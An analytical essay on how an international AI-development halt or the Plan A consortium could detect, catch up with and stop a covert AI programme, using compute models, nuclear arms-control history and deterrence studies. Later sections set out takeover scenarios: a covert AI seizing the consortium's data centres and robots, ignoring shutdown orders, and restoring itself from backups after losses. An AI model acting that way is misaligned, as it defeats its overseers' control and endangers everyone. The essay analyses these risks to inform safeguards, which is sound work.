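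Another participant objected that secrecy would not keep the methods from the two governments most able to cheat, because their officials would be inside each other's laboratories. The critic answered that delay was valuable in itself, and that two governments having a dangerous algorithm would be very bad but still better than everyone having it.

How much the consortium gains by keeping its research secret therefore depends on who is cheating. Secrecy would most hinder a private group or a country with no inspectors in the laboratories. An assessor should assume that a covert programme run by the American or Chinese government would learn nearly as much under restricted research as under full publication.

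Under a halt like MIRI's, there would be far fewer new methods to leak. A covert programme could copy whatever was public when the treaty took effect, including open-weight models, but would have to make most further progress itself. If governments signed only after AI could do most AI research, the programme might be able to copy that ability too.

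## Testing whether the consortium could catch up

If inspectors found a covert programme that was already ahead, the consortium could lift its capability ceiling and use its own chips for the same research. With far more compute, the consortium should advance faster, but it would have to close the gap before the programme finished.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a programme has worked in secret for seven years with a slowdown factor of 14, while the consortium has made no progress at all. At full speed, the consortium could do the same work in six months (7 ÷ 14). The programme would keep advancing in the meantime, so the consortium would draw level after about six and a half months. For a programme that has worked for *t* years with a slowdown factor of *S*,

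catch-up time = *t* / (*S* − 1)

The answer depends heavily on λ, which measures how much research speeds up with more compute.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | λ | Slowdown factor | Time to close a seven-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.7 | 41 | 2 months |
| 500,000 | 0.5 | 14 | 6.5 months |
| 1.5 million | 0.5 | 8.2 | 1 year |
| 500,000 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 1.8 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 years |

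These figures assume that the consortium pools 100 million H100e of research compute. In the comments on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, one of the plan's authors estimates that a covert programme would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the covert programme's compute deficit is 30-fold and λ is 0.5, the consortium would take about 19 months to close the seven-year lead. Rival companies that refused to pool their chips could therefore take much longer to catch up than the table suggests.

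The consortium might also start from a better position than in the example. Under a rising ceiling, it would already have done some of the work. If inspectors seized the programme's records, the consortium could also copy its methods.

Extra chips can't speed up everything. A reader of Forethought's critique of Plan A points out that if an experiment has to take a week, no amount of compute will produce the result sooner. That delay matters little in a six-month effort, but it is a serious problem wherever the formula estimates that the effort would take only days.

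The consortium may also not want to catch up, because it would have to quickly build the kind of AI its members had agreed was too dangerous. If Scher and colleagues are right to fear losing control of such AI, the outcome would be about as bad as if the secret programme had stayed ahead.

### When discovery comes too late

If the consortium needs *W* years at full speed to reach superintelligence from where the halt began, the programme needs *S* × *W* years. To finish first, the consortium has to start before the programme has been running for (*S* − 1) × *W* years, while the programme is still more than *W* years from finishing.

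In the seven-year example, if six months of full-speed work had remained when the halt began, the programme would be finishing just as the inspectors found it. The consortium would finish six months later, and could have tied only by starting six months before the discovery.

The consortium would probably be slow to start catching up after it discovered the secret programme. Its members would argue about the evidence, then about whether to lift the ceiling, and engineers would have to move chips from other work. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion imagined a delay over a much smaller problem under Plan A. In that scenario, an Indian company publishes too little about a new training method, others copy it, and more than two months pass before the American regulator telephones the President, who is by then busy with a war in the Middle East and other matters.

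The next table allows a year for all this. It again uses a slowdown factor of 14 and a 10% annual chance of detection.

| Work left for the consortium at full speed | Programme finishes after | Consortium must start by | Inspectors must find it by | Chance it is still secret then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 years | 13 years | 12 years | 28% |
| 6 months | 7 years | 6.5 years | 5.5 years | 56% |
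| 3 months | 3.5 years | 3.25 years | 2.25 years | 79% |
| 1 month | 14 months | 13 months | 1 month | 99% |

A year's delay in responding to a secret programme makes little difference if the halt began early, but it makes discovering the programme almost useless if the halt began a month before superintelligence. The consortium can shorten the delay by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a response and whose chips would be used for catch-up research.

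### When a lead would keep growing

When AI does a programme's research, better software lets the same chips do more of it. A programme with a large enough lead in software might therefore advance faster than the consortium despite having fewer chips.

The growth model shows how large that lead would have to be. When AI does all the research, software efficiency *A* grows at the rate

*g* = *k* · *A*^(λ−β) · *C*^λ

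where *C* is compute and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *a* be the programme's software efficiency divided by the consortium's, and *D* the compute deficit. The programme grows faster than the consortium if *a*^(λ−β) is greater than *D*^λ. If λ is greater than β, this means

*a* > *D*^(λ/(λ−β))

If λ is equal to β or smaller, better software never makes up for the missing chips, and the lead starts to shrink as soon as the consortium goes to full speed.

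With a deficit of 200 and λ at 0.6, the programme's software would have to be 40,000 times as efficient as the consortium's if β is 0.3, and 8 million times as efficient if β is 0.4. Those leads equal roughly 10 and 14 years of progress at the historical rate of about threefold a year. The values of λ and β are only illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to β.

A programme whose progress accelerates could reach these thresholds quite suddenly, even if they look far off. With λ at 0.6 the slowdown factor is 24, so if the consortium needed one year to finish, the programme would need 24 years. If β is 0.3, the programme's software would be about six times as efficient as at the start after ten years, 390 times after 20, 4,000 times after 22 and more than 40,000 times after 23, with one year to go.

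That is the deadline from the previous calculation, (24 − 1) × 1. Both sides follow the same progress curve, but the consortium moves along it 24 times faster. It therefore catches up if it starts before the deadline, even if progress is accelerating, while the lead grows if it starts later. An assessor therefore shouldn't count a growing lead as a separate danger from late discovery.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result. It lets software improve without limit, which can't be right. If the best possible software were only 10,000 times as efficient as today's, the programme could never reach the 40,000-fold threshold. Its software would eventually stop improving, and the consortium would reach the same software with 200 times as many chips. The model also holds the programme's chips constant, although a programme that no longer needed to hide could buy or seize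 more. Finally, it assumes the programme leaves the consortium alone, but the programme might use its better AI to attack the consortium's data centres or steal from them.

### Warning time in nuclear arms control

Nuclear planners faced a version of this problem in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by advisers to the US government, concluded that inspection alone could not make a ban safe. Its plan had to warn of danger early enough for other countries to act, and to leave a country such as the United States relatively secure if the arrangement collapsed.

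*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and the plants. Anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. The authority would also spread its plants among countries in a strategic balance. A country that seized the plants on its territory would give itself away, and the others could take over the plants on theirs and prepare for atomic war. The plan therefore did not rely on stopping a cheat at once, because the others would make their own bombs in the time the cheat needed to make its bombs.

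Jerome Wiesner, who chaired the guest editorial board of *Daedalus*'s 1960 special issue *Arms Control*, argued that small hidden arsenals matter more as legal ones shrink. A rival's ten secret bombs matter very little to a country with 5,000 of its own, but if that country had given up all its bombs, the rival would have a monopoly.

Thomas Schelling, an economist writing in the same issue, argued that countries would still know how to make weapons after complete disarmament, so a crisis could turn into a race to rearm. Peace would then depend partly on nobody expecting to win that race. According to the Hudson Institute, the idea of deterring an enemy with weapons that a country could build, but has not built, dates back almost to the start of the nuclear age. Strategists have called it "weaponless deterrence" and "countervailing reconstitution", and it remains controversial.

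How much warning is enough depends on the circumstances. In a study of verifying nuclear disarmament, Fetter (1997) first worked out what standard of verification inspectors could achieve, then asked in what political circumstances that standard would be adequate. For an AI agreement, warning is enough if it gives the consortium time to decide and then to catch up.

Catching up is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons because a covert programme that reached superintelligence a year before the consortium might already have used its lead by the time the consortium got there. A country that rebuilt its nuclear arsenal a year after its rival could still deter an attack, provided that it survived the year.

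### How the agreement's design changes the reserve

The compute deficit in these calculations is a ratio, so an agreement can change it by changing how many chips either side has. In the next table, the covert programme still has 100,000 H100e and a seven-year lead, but the consortium's reserve varies. λ is 0.5 throughout.

| Agreement | Consortium's research compute (H100e) | Compute deficit | Time to close the lead |
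|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, at the start | 100 million | 1,000 | 3 months |
| Plan A, in 2033 | 10 billion | 100,000 | 8 days |
| Halt that keeps existing chips | 10 million | 100 | 9 months |
| Halt that destroys most chips | 1 million | 10 | 3 years |
| Halt that destroys all AI chips and their factories | None | – | 10–20 years to rebuild first |

The halt's reserve is smaller than Plan A's here mainly because the halt begins earlier. If governments stopped AI development in 2029, they would also have a reserve of about 100 million H100e. The eight-day figure for 2033 is much too short to take literally, because some experiments would take longer.

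MIRI's treaty would keep the reserve in working order, since MIRI expects a strong legal market for monitored chips. Researchers would be harder to keep in reserve. MIRI imagines OpenAI becoming a company that only builds products from existing models, with American and Chinese auditors in its offices. After 20 years of that, most people who had trained a frontier model would have retired or forgotten how, and the consortium would need time to train their successors, which the table doesn't account for.

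The argument over destroying chips concerns Plan S, a long shutdown that Plan A describes as an alternative to its own proposal. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion wanted the parties to go further by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making them, and by dispersing the engineers. If the agreement then collapsed, everyone would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge AI again, which would give diplomats time to revive the deal.

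China's experience suggests that the estimate is reasonable. Another participant dates China's attempt to build an advanced lithography machine to about 2019, so the work will have taken about nine years even if China meets its 2028 target for working chips. But China had to work out much of the technology for itself. A country that had built such machines before might be quicker, even with its engineers dispersed.

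A Plan A author replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert programme with 100,000 chips gains little geopolitical advantage under Plan A, but it might gain a lot if the world had destroyed its other chips. Wiesner made the same point about small arsenals of bombs.

The critic was less afraid of covert programmes. He thought only the United States or China could hide so many chips, and that a government frightened enough to blow up its own factories probably wouldn't want to cheat. If one did, he expected spies to find the programme and bombers to destroy it. His proposal therefore depends on detection and force, and hardly at all on the consortium catching up. If detection or force failed, the consortium would have no reserve to fall back on.

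Both sides have a point, because they are worried about different failures. If the agreement collapses openly, having fewer chips gives everyone more time to negotiate. But if one party cheats in secret, the others need a large stock. An agreement could try to address both failures by freezing the legal stock at many times the largest plausible hidden one. The ideas that *Plan A* proposes for development include an arms-control treaty limiting how many AI chips each country owns or acquires.

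The hidden stock might also shrink for reasons other than chip failures. Another participant expected that over a long shutdown, officials would change their minds or leak information, and owners would sell chips to buy-back programmes. If the hidden stock fell faster than the legal one, the deficit would grow even though both sides had fewer chips. This participant would also ban research into better chips, because if a shutdown ended after decades of such research, progress could then be much faster than if there had been no shutdown.

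### The danger of a large reserve

In Forethought's critique of Plan A, Tom Davidson compares the plan's growing stock of chips to "dry tinder". World compute would grow about 100-fold between 2033 and 2040, after already growing 100-fold before that. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes the final dash to superintelligence about five times faster (a λ of about 0.7). Davidson calculates that a dash that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040.

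The one-day figure is open to the objection about experiments that take a week, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. Even two weeks would give a consortium very little time to notice anything, let alone agree on a response.

This hardly helps a programme with only 100,000 hidden chips. The danger comes from members who misuse the data centres they have declared. Davidson cites Plan A's projection that in 2040 the United States will have 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%. If China broke away with its share, the others would have only four times as much compute, and with λ at 0.5 China would take twice as long as they would to do the same work. If the others could finish in two weeks, China would need four, so they would have two weeks to discover the breakaway and start their own effort. If the United States broke away, the others would have about five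 days.

Those figures assume that everyone else pools their chips immediately. Davidson also expects more and more companies and countries to acquire enough compute for a dangerous dash of their own. Each might fear that another would go first, as in Schelling's race to rearm, but this race would be very short.

Plan A accepts the problem. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo says that a race after a failed deal might use ten or even a hundred times as much compute as a race without a deal. The plan therefore provides for destroying the chips built since the deal. Each country would keep chips matching its pre-deal stock in storage, safe from this destruction. Davidson calculates that the United States would then have ten times as much compute as China, compared with about twice as much before the destruction. A consortium that destroyed the newer chips would be left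 with roughly the compute it had when it signed the deal.

How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. Davidson grants that if a dash to superintelligence is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any dash, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the extra chips could create a new danger.

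His alternative is to stop building chips and factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. A staff member at Lightcone, a nonprofit that contributed to Plan A, favours something similar and thinks that in many cases it would provide 15 to 30 years. The drawback is that a covert programme can copy software. Davidson suggests improving security and preferring methods that work only at large scale. Developers could also design software and chips together, so that stolen software would run badly on a covert programme's hardware. Nobody has shown how well this would work.

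He also thinks that starting with hardware would be a harder mistake to undo than starting with software. A consortium that began with software could build more data centres later if it needed them, but one that began with data centres would have to persuade their owners to destroy them to reverse its choice. That seems a good reason to start with fewer chips, as long as the legal stock is still much larger than any hidden one. Plan A's initial deficit of 200 is enough to close a seven-year lead in about six months. Raising it to 20,000 would save at most a few months against a hidden programme, but would greatly increase what a member could do with its own declared chips.

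### A supervised shadow project

After several years without frontier research, the consortium might have little idea how far a covert programme had got or how urgently to respond. MIRI discusses running a supervised shadow project to try to find out, using about as many chips as a cheat might have.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* similarly argued that the international authority should be allowed to do its own research, because an agency that only policed others would soon "not know enough" to recognise new dangers or new ways of evading the rules. The uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used a great deal of power, but the report warned that this was "not a law of nature". That warning was right, because centrifuges later made much smaller plants possible, including those Iran built in secret.

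An AI shadow project could likewise warn inspectors that hidden programmes now needed fewer chips, or that a new kind of hardware had become useful. It could also help the consortium catch up faster. If the shadow team had kept pace with the secret programme, the consortium would already have the methods and could run them on far more chips as soon as it lifted its ceiling.

To MIRI's researcher, the idea sometimes looks like ordinary security testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, and sometimes like a proposal that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff". He argues that if international supervision were enough to make this research safe, the world could let AI development continue under supervision instead of halting it. He thinks that strategy would carry an unacceptable risk of losing control. But he also dislikes knowing nothing about a rival's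 progress for decades, and would leave the decision to the negotiators.

The shadow project would also be a tempting target for theft. A covert programme that stole its results would gain years of research without having to do it, and officials from the governments most able to cheat would probably be supervising the work. The consortium could also be misled by the project's results. If the team found nothing in five years, that would show that a typical effort of that size makes slow progress, but the covert programme might have been luckier.

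The consortium could limit these risks by stopping the project well short of superintelligence, at a level its members had agreed beforehand. The shadow team could then tell them roughly when a cheat would reach that level, though not what the cheat would do next. If the team reached it in four years instead of the expected ten, the consortium could tighten inspections or search for smaller sites without taking its own project any further. A more modest version would only test whether known methods run on fewer or cruder chips. The consortium would learn less about how far a cheat had got, but there would also be much less to steal.

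## Judging whether a lead becomes lasting power

A covert programme could have the most capable AI in the world and still be unable to stop anyone else from building a better one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough technological and other advantages for "complete world domination" (as given in *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to the book). To judge the objection about cheating, an assessor needs to know whether the programme's lead would be decisive, meaning large enough to prevent everyone else from catching up or resisting.

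Grace adds that AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, because its copies might work for many owners. New technologies usually do end up with many owners. A covert programme would be unusual in controlling every copy of its best AI, but it would have far fewer copies than the consortium had of its models.

### Whether a lead of months could be enough

Bostrom noted that leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rival. He argued that if AI improved fast enough, even a project that started just behind the leader might be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence.

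Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a reply to Grace's guide, thinks small groups usually get overtaken. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A covert programme would be larger, since 500,000 H100s at about $40,000 each would cost $20 billion. In the same proportion, it would need to become roughly 500 times more productive. One reader objected that a project could win by defeating the world's armies or by stealing, without outproducing everyone. Christiano replied that a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to get away with seizing everyone else's. But he agreed that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world, and a covert programme is designed to surprise.

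Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even gradual progress could give one project such an advantage. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Several times in the past 300 years, he thought, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead in that period. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would get far enough ahead.

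He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which also helps its rival, the lead in time shrinks.

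This correction applies well to Plan A, where companies would publish most new methods, but poorly to a halt, where the rest of the world would publish very little. Kokotajlo still thinks a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. With 500,000 H100e, a covert programme would have only 0.5% of the research compute in Plan A's storyline, but under a halt it might be doing nearly all of the world's frontier research.

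The consortium might need six and a half months to close a seven-year lead. That is within Kokotajlo's range, so a lead of this size could matter. However, his historical examples were leads in finished ships and aircraft, whereas the covert programme's lead would be in software.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still built its own. Readers of Grace's guide disagreed about whether the Americans could have prevented this by attacking at once. One thought so, while another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The United States chose not to attack, so its lead was temporary.

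### How many AI workers the hidden chips could run

The programme's hidden stock of chips limits how much work its AI could do at once. Suppose an AI worker does a skilled person's job at a person's speed and needs between 0.1 and 10 H100e. The middle value, 1 H100e, fits a common but very rough estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The next table also assumes that both sides use all their chips to run workers and have equally efficient software.

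| H100e per worker | Covert programme (500,000 H100e) | World under an early halt (20 million) | World under Plan A, 2029 (200 million) | World under Plan A, 2033 (20 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 million | 200 million | 2 billion | 200 billion |
| 1 | 500,000 | 20 million | 200 million | 20 billion |
| 10 | 50,000 | 2 million | 20 million | 2 billion |

AI workers can work all 168 hours of the week, so each can do the work of about four people on 40-hour weeks. The hidden stock could therefore do the work of between 210,000 full-time staff, about the workforce of a very large arms company, and 21 million, the workforce of a medium-sized country.

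The rest of the world would have about 40 times as many AI workers as the secret programme under an early halt, 400 times as many in 2029 and 40,000 times as many in 2033. To close the 2029 gap with better software alone, the programme would need software 400 times as efficient, which is about five and a half years of progress at the historical rate of threefold a year.

The number of workers matters a lot for work that divides into many separate tasks, such as running factories or repairing millions of vulnerable computers. It matters less for inventing a weapon or finding a flaw nobody else has noticed, where 50,000 much better researchers might beat 20 million ordinary ones.

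A large volume of AI output doesn't by itself bring power. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, estimated that the United States had more than five million AI chips, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain. It observed that this had not yet changed the foundations of national power. Either AI was not capable enough or nobody had learned how to use so much of it. A covert programme would have about a tenth as many chips, and even if its AI were capable enough, it would still have to learn how to use it on a large scale.

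### Factories, robots and energy

To defeat the consortium in a conventional war, the programme would need weapons, and therefore factories, energy and probably robots. One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion expected other countries to notice this build-up in a world that had given up advanced computing and robotics, because a state that began building robots to build better robots, then more chips and drones, would have no similar activity to hide it among. He made an exception for an AI capable enough to produce an invincible army in a basement without existing industry.

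AI might reduce how much the programme had to spend. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, even without better robots. Much of the cost of aerospace equipment is for intellectual work. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales account for another 21–22%.

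Those figures don't support Pimpale's tenfold reduction. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the companies would still have to pay for making and launching their products, which accounts for 31–51% of their spending, so costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold fall would require these remaining costs to drop by about 70–80% as well. Pimpale thinks components could become much cheaper, citing a navigation device for satellites that can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. This is possible, but it depends on suppliers automating their work too, and a secret programme could not easily ask them to.

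Armed forces also take time to absorb new equipment. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect would depend mostly on how well armed forces assimilated it. A covert programme would have to hide its AI from most of its own country's soldiers, so they could not train with it.

Each of these delays gives the consortium time to catch up. If the programme needed three years to build a decisive military force and the consortium could catch up in six and a half months, the lead would disappear long before the force was ready. The lead might last if the parties had destroyed their chips and needed 10 to 20 years to rebuild.

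### Cyberattack, persuasion and new weapons

A programme could attack computer networks using the chips it already had, so this route would probably be available sooner than a military build-up. It is very hard to assess, because nobody knows whether advanced AI will help attackers more than defenders. The consortium's much larger number of AI workers would help it find and fix flaws, provided it could set them to work before the attack.

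Persuasion needs even less equipment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and nuclear weapons, predicts that superhuman AI would be very effective at manipulating a leader who has no AI to help. A leader with a trusted AI adviser would be harder to fool, partly because the adviser could argue for the truth. Leaders would have much better AI advisers under Plan A than under a long halt, when they would have only old models. However, an adviser that the covert programme had tampered with would be worse than none.

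In his review, Kokotajlo pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones without defeating them. He imagined a company capturing the US government through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism. The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are a favourite example, since each expedition began with only a few hundred men. Critics reply that disease and huge numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo responded in the comments on Grace's guide that an AI would have allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge afterwards.

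The other possibility is that the programme discovers something it can use with very little manufacturing. Pruet and colleagues warn that outsiders may find it essentially impossible to detect an important discovery made inside a small data centre. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography years before others published the idea, and kept it secret. A new way of breaking codes could be useful immediately, whereas a new physical weapon would normally need materials, tests and a means of delivery. Inspectors could look for these, but the quantities of material needed might be small.

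### Taking over the consortium's machines

A covert AI might not need to build much if it could take over what the consortium had already built. For this reason, the participant who expected a robot army to be visible under a halt thought Plan A was more exposed. A smarter AI could plan how to move a few per cent of the world's computing out of bombers' reach, then connect it to an existing economy full of robots and drones.

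If the programme captured 2% of the 20 billion H100e that would exist under Plan A in 2033, it would gain 400 million, or 800 times its own hidden stock. Under a halt with 20 million H100e, the same 2% would be 400,000. There would probably also be fewer robots to capture under a halt.

However, the consortium under Plan A would have billions of AI workers to defend it. They would probably be enough against a programme only slightly ahead, because the few copies of its AI would face a vast number of AIs that are nearly as capable. They would be less useful if the covert AI is so much better that the defenders can't recognise its attacks, or if most of their systems share a flaw.

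The consortium could reduce its exposure by making sure people on site can cut power to data centres and robots without going through software. It could also avoid running the same software everywhere. Without such precautions, rapid growth in chips and robots might make a lead in software more dangerous, even though it would also shorten the time needed to catch up.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

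Nuclear weapons let a country resist a much stronger one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage on the issues Russia cares about most, because Russia can always threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war.

This protection depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state gains a decisive strategic advantage if it can disable every other state's arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. A covert programme's sponsor would probably face several nuclear powers and would have to disarm all of them.

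Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying the weapons, disabling the systems that order their launch, or shooting down the missiles. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable.

**Submarines.** Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect wakes. Pimpale proposes a dense network of radar and laser satellites, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find. In clear weather, he says, lasers could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Winter-Levy objects that covering even part of the ocean would take a huge number of drones, most of which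 have little endurance. Defenders could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys.

Winter-Levy cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. That forecast may not hold if AI greatly accelerates research. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, which would bring a century of progress by 2040. At that rate, 20 years of progress would take two years. An attacker would still have to build the sensors and deploy them at sea.

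The attacker would also have to find every submarine. If a country had ten at sea and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Even at 99% each, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one survived. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

**Mobile missiles.** Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which are probably easier for AI to find because it is already good at searching large numbers of satellite images. But a country can cheaply cover roads with netting, build decoys and drive its launchers faster, even if its AI is worse than the attacker's.

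Winter-Levy thought cyberattacks on nuclear command systems were the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, but also the most uncertain. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. An attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery and perhaps war. Cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically. A successful cyberattack might still delay the response, giving the attacker more time to hunt for surviving weapons.

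**Missile defence.** Any defence has to be cheaper to expand than the missiles it stops. Pimpale gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, and suggests that AI could bring the interceptor down to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a tenfold fall for military hardware, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need over 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy one North Korean missile, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth. Even at $100,000 each, these would cost over $160 million. Defences in space also could not stop a bomb delivered by torpedo or smuggled in beforehand.

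Pimpale's best reply is that an attacker doesn't need any one of these methods to work perfectly. A strike that destroyed most of the weapons would leave fewer for missile defence to stop. He also argues that more accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, cutting the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and making leaders more willing to order an attack.

Still, the attacker's leaders would have to trust the plan. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that reported, with complete certainty, the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. Nobody could rehearse the full attack, and the attacker could lose its largest cities if the plan were slightly wrong.

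Much of the case for deterrence assumes that rivals would notice and respond to AI progress. A covert programme might design an attack unnoticed, but rivals would notice its satellites, interceptors and fleets of drones. The Trump administration estimated that its Golden Dome missile shield would take three years, an estimate that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. A cyberattack would give much less warning, and Lalwani accepts that very fast AI progress could change her conclusion.

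The essay concludes that nuclear weapons mostly give a country time, and that the country needs its own AI to use that time. It therefore predicts that China would keep its deterrent against an American lead, Russia would steadily weaken, and smaller nuclear powers would be the most vulnerable. If China were the one cheating, it would also have only about 600 warheads to attack with. The essay also describes how a leader in AI might get around deterrence by making a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war. This would take years and be hard to sustain against a consortium that was catching up.

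Deterrence would therefore probably survive a lead of months, but an assessor should be much less confident that it would survive a lead of several years.

### Losing control inside the covert programme

A lasting lead might belong to the secret programme's own AI rather than to the state that cheated. Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage, but he did not expect its human leaders to take over the world and was more worried that its AI would.

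A covert programme seems more likely than a legitimate one to lose control of its AI. It would have few chips to spare for safety tests and no outside reviewers, and its staff would be hurrying to finish before inspectors found them. If something went wrong, they would have a strong reason not to ask other countries for help. The programme could copy the consortium's published safety research, but that research might not cover an AI more capable than any the consortium had built.

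To take purely illustrative numbers, a programme might have a 30% chance of producing an AI capable of dominating the world, and a 50% chance of losing control of any such AI. Its sponsor would then have only a 15% chance of gaining that power for itself, and an equal chance of causing a disaster for everyone, including itself.

Nuclear deterrence might also work less well against an AI that nobody controlled. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader pointed out that an AI could restore lost copies from backups, so it might accept losing 99% of its side if the survivors could rebuild unopposed. The author agreed that such an AI would need less of an advantage before attacking than a government that cared about its citizens would.

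Fear of losing control may discourage cheating, as the critic who wanted to dismantle the chip supply chain expected. Another participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion replied that each country could still gain power by developing AI somewhat further than was best for both, and that if they thought AI was more dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that. The reply is right about the incentive to go slightly over the limit, but less convincing about building superintelligence, because a government that believed the warnings would expect to lose its own power too.

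### Signs that a lead is temporary or permanent

A lead is temporary if the consortium can catch up before the programme turns its AI into power that others can't resist. Some of the conditions that determine this are observable.

| What to observe | Signs of a temporary lead | Signs of a permanent lead |
|---|---|---|
| The consortium's research | It has started, on far more chips than the programme has | It can't start for years, or the programme has disabled its data centres |
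| Industry | The sponsor has no unexplained factories, power plants or satellite launches | The sponsor's output of chips, robots or weapons is growing faster than anyone can match |
| Nuclear forces | Submarines remain hidden and leaders can reach them by several independent routes | Other countries repeatedly track the submarines, or warning and command systems fail without explanation |
| The consortium's machines | Operators can disconnect data centres and robots by hand | Intruders return after operators remove them, or machines ignore shutdown orders |
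| The covert AI | Its sponsor can still shut it down | It keeps running after its sponsor tries to stop it |

Inspectors would probably see factories and satellites well before these became decisive, but they might not detect an intrusion into a command network until the attacker used it. The absence of any detected intrusion is therefore only weak evidence that a lead is still temporary.

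## Judging whether threats or force could stop it

Besides catching up, the consortium could try to stop a covert programme directly, and the threat of this might deter a government from starting one. MIRI's draft treaty allows inspections at 24 hours' notice. If those fail, it provides for sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or disabling of hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy data centres. Harsher responses generally require the consortium to know more about the programme.

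| Response | What the consortium must know | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for inspection | Enough to suspect a particular site | About a day, if the state lets inspectors in |
| Sanctions | That a programme exists | Years |
| Cyber sabotage | Where it is and what systems it runs | Months or years to prepare |
| Strikes on data centres | Where most of the chips are and how advanced the AI is | Hours once leaders give the order |

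### Inspections and sanctions

A state with something to hide will probably refuse an inspection. A MIRI researcher expects leaders who fear extinction to respond with "verification at gunpoint", threatening to destroy the AI infrastructure of any state that can't prove it is complying. But a compliant state might be unable to prove it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that, because of smuggling, even the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China are. If so, it couldn't account for all of them when given an ultimatum.

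Sanctions don't require the consortium to find the programme, but they are slow. The European Union embargoed Iranian oil in 2012, and Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept building nuclear weapons under severe sanctions. If a covert programme needed seven years and inspectors found it after five and a half, sanctions would have 18 months to work, half as long as they took with Iran. They would also do little direct damage to a programme already operating without legal chip imports, and most of the cost would fall on the rest of its sponsor's economy.

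### Sabotage and strikes

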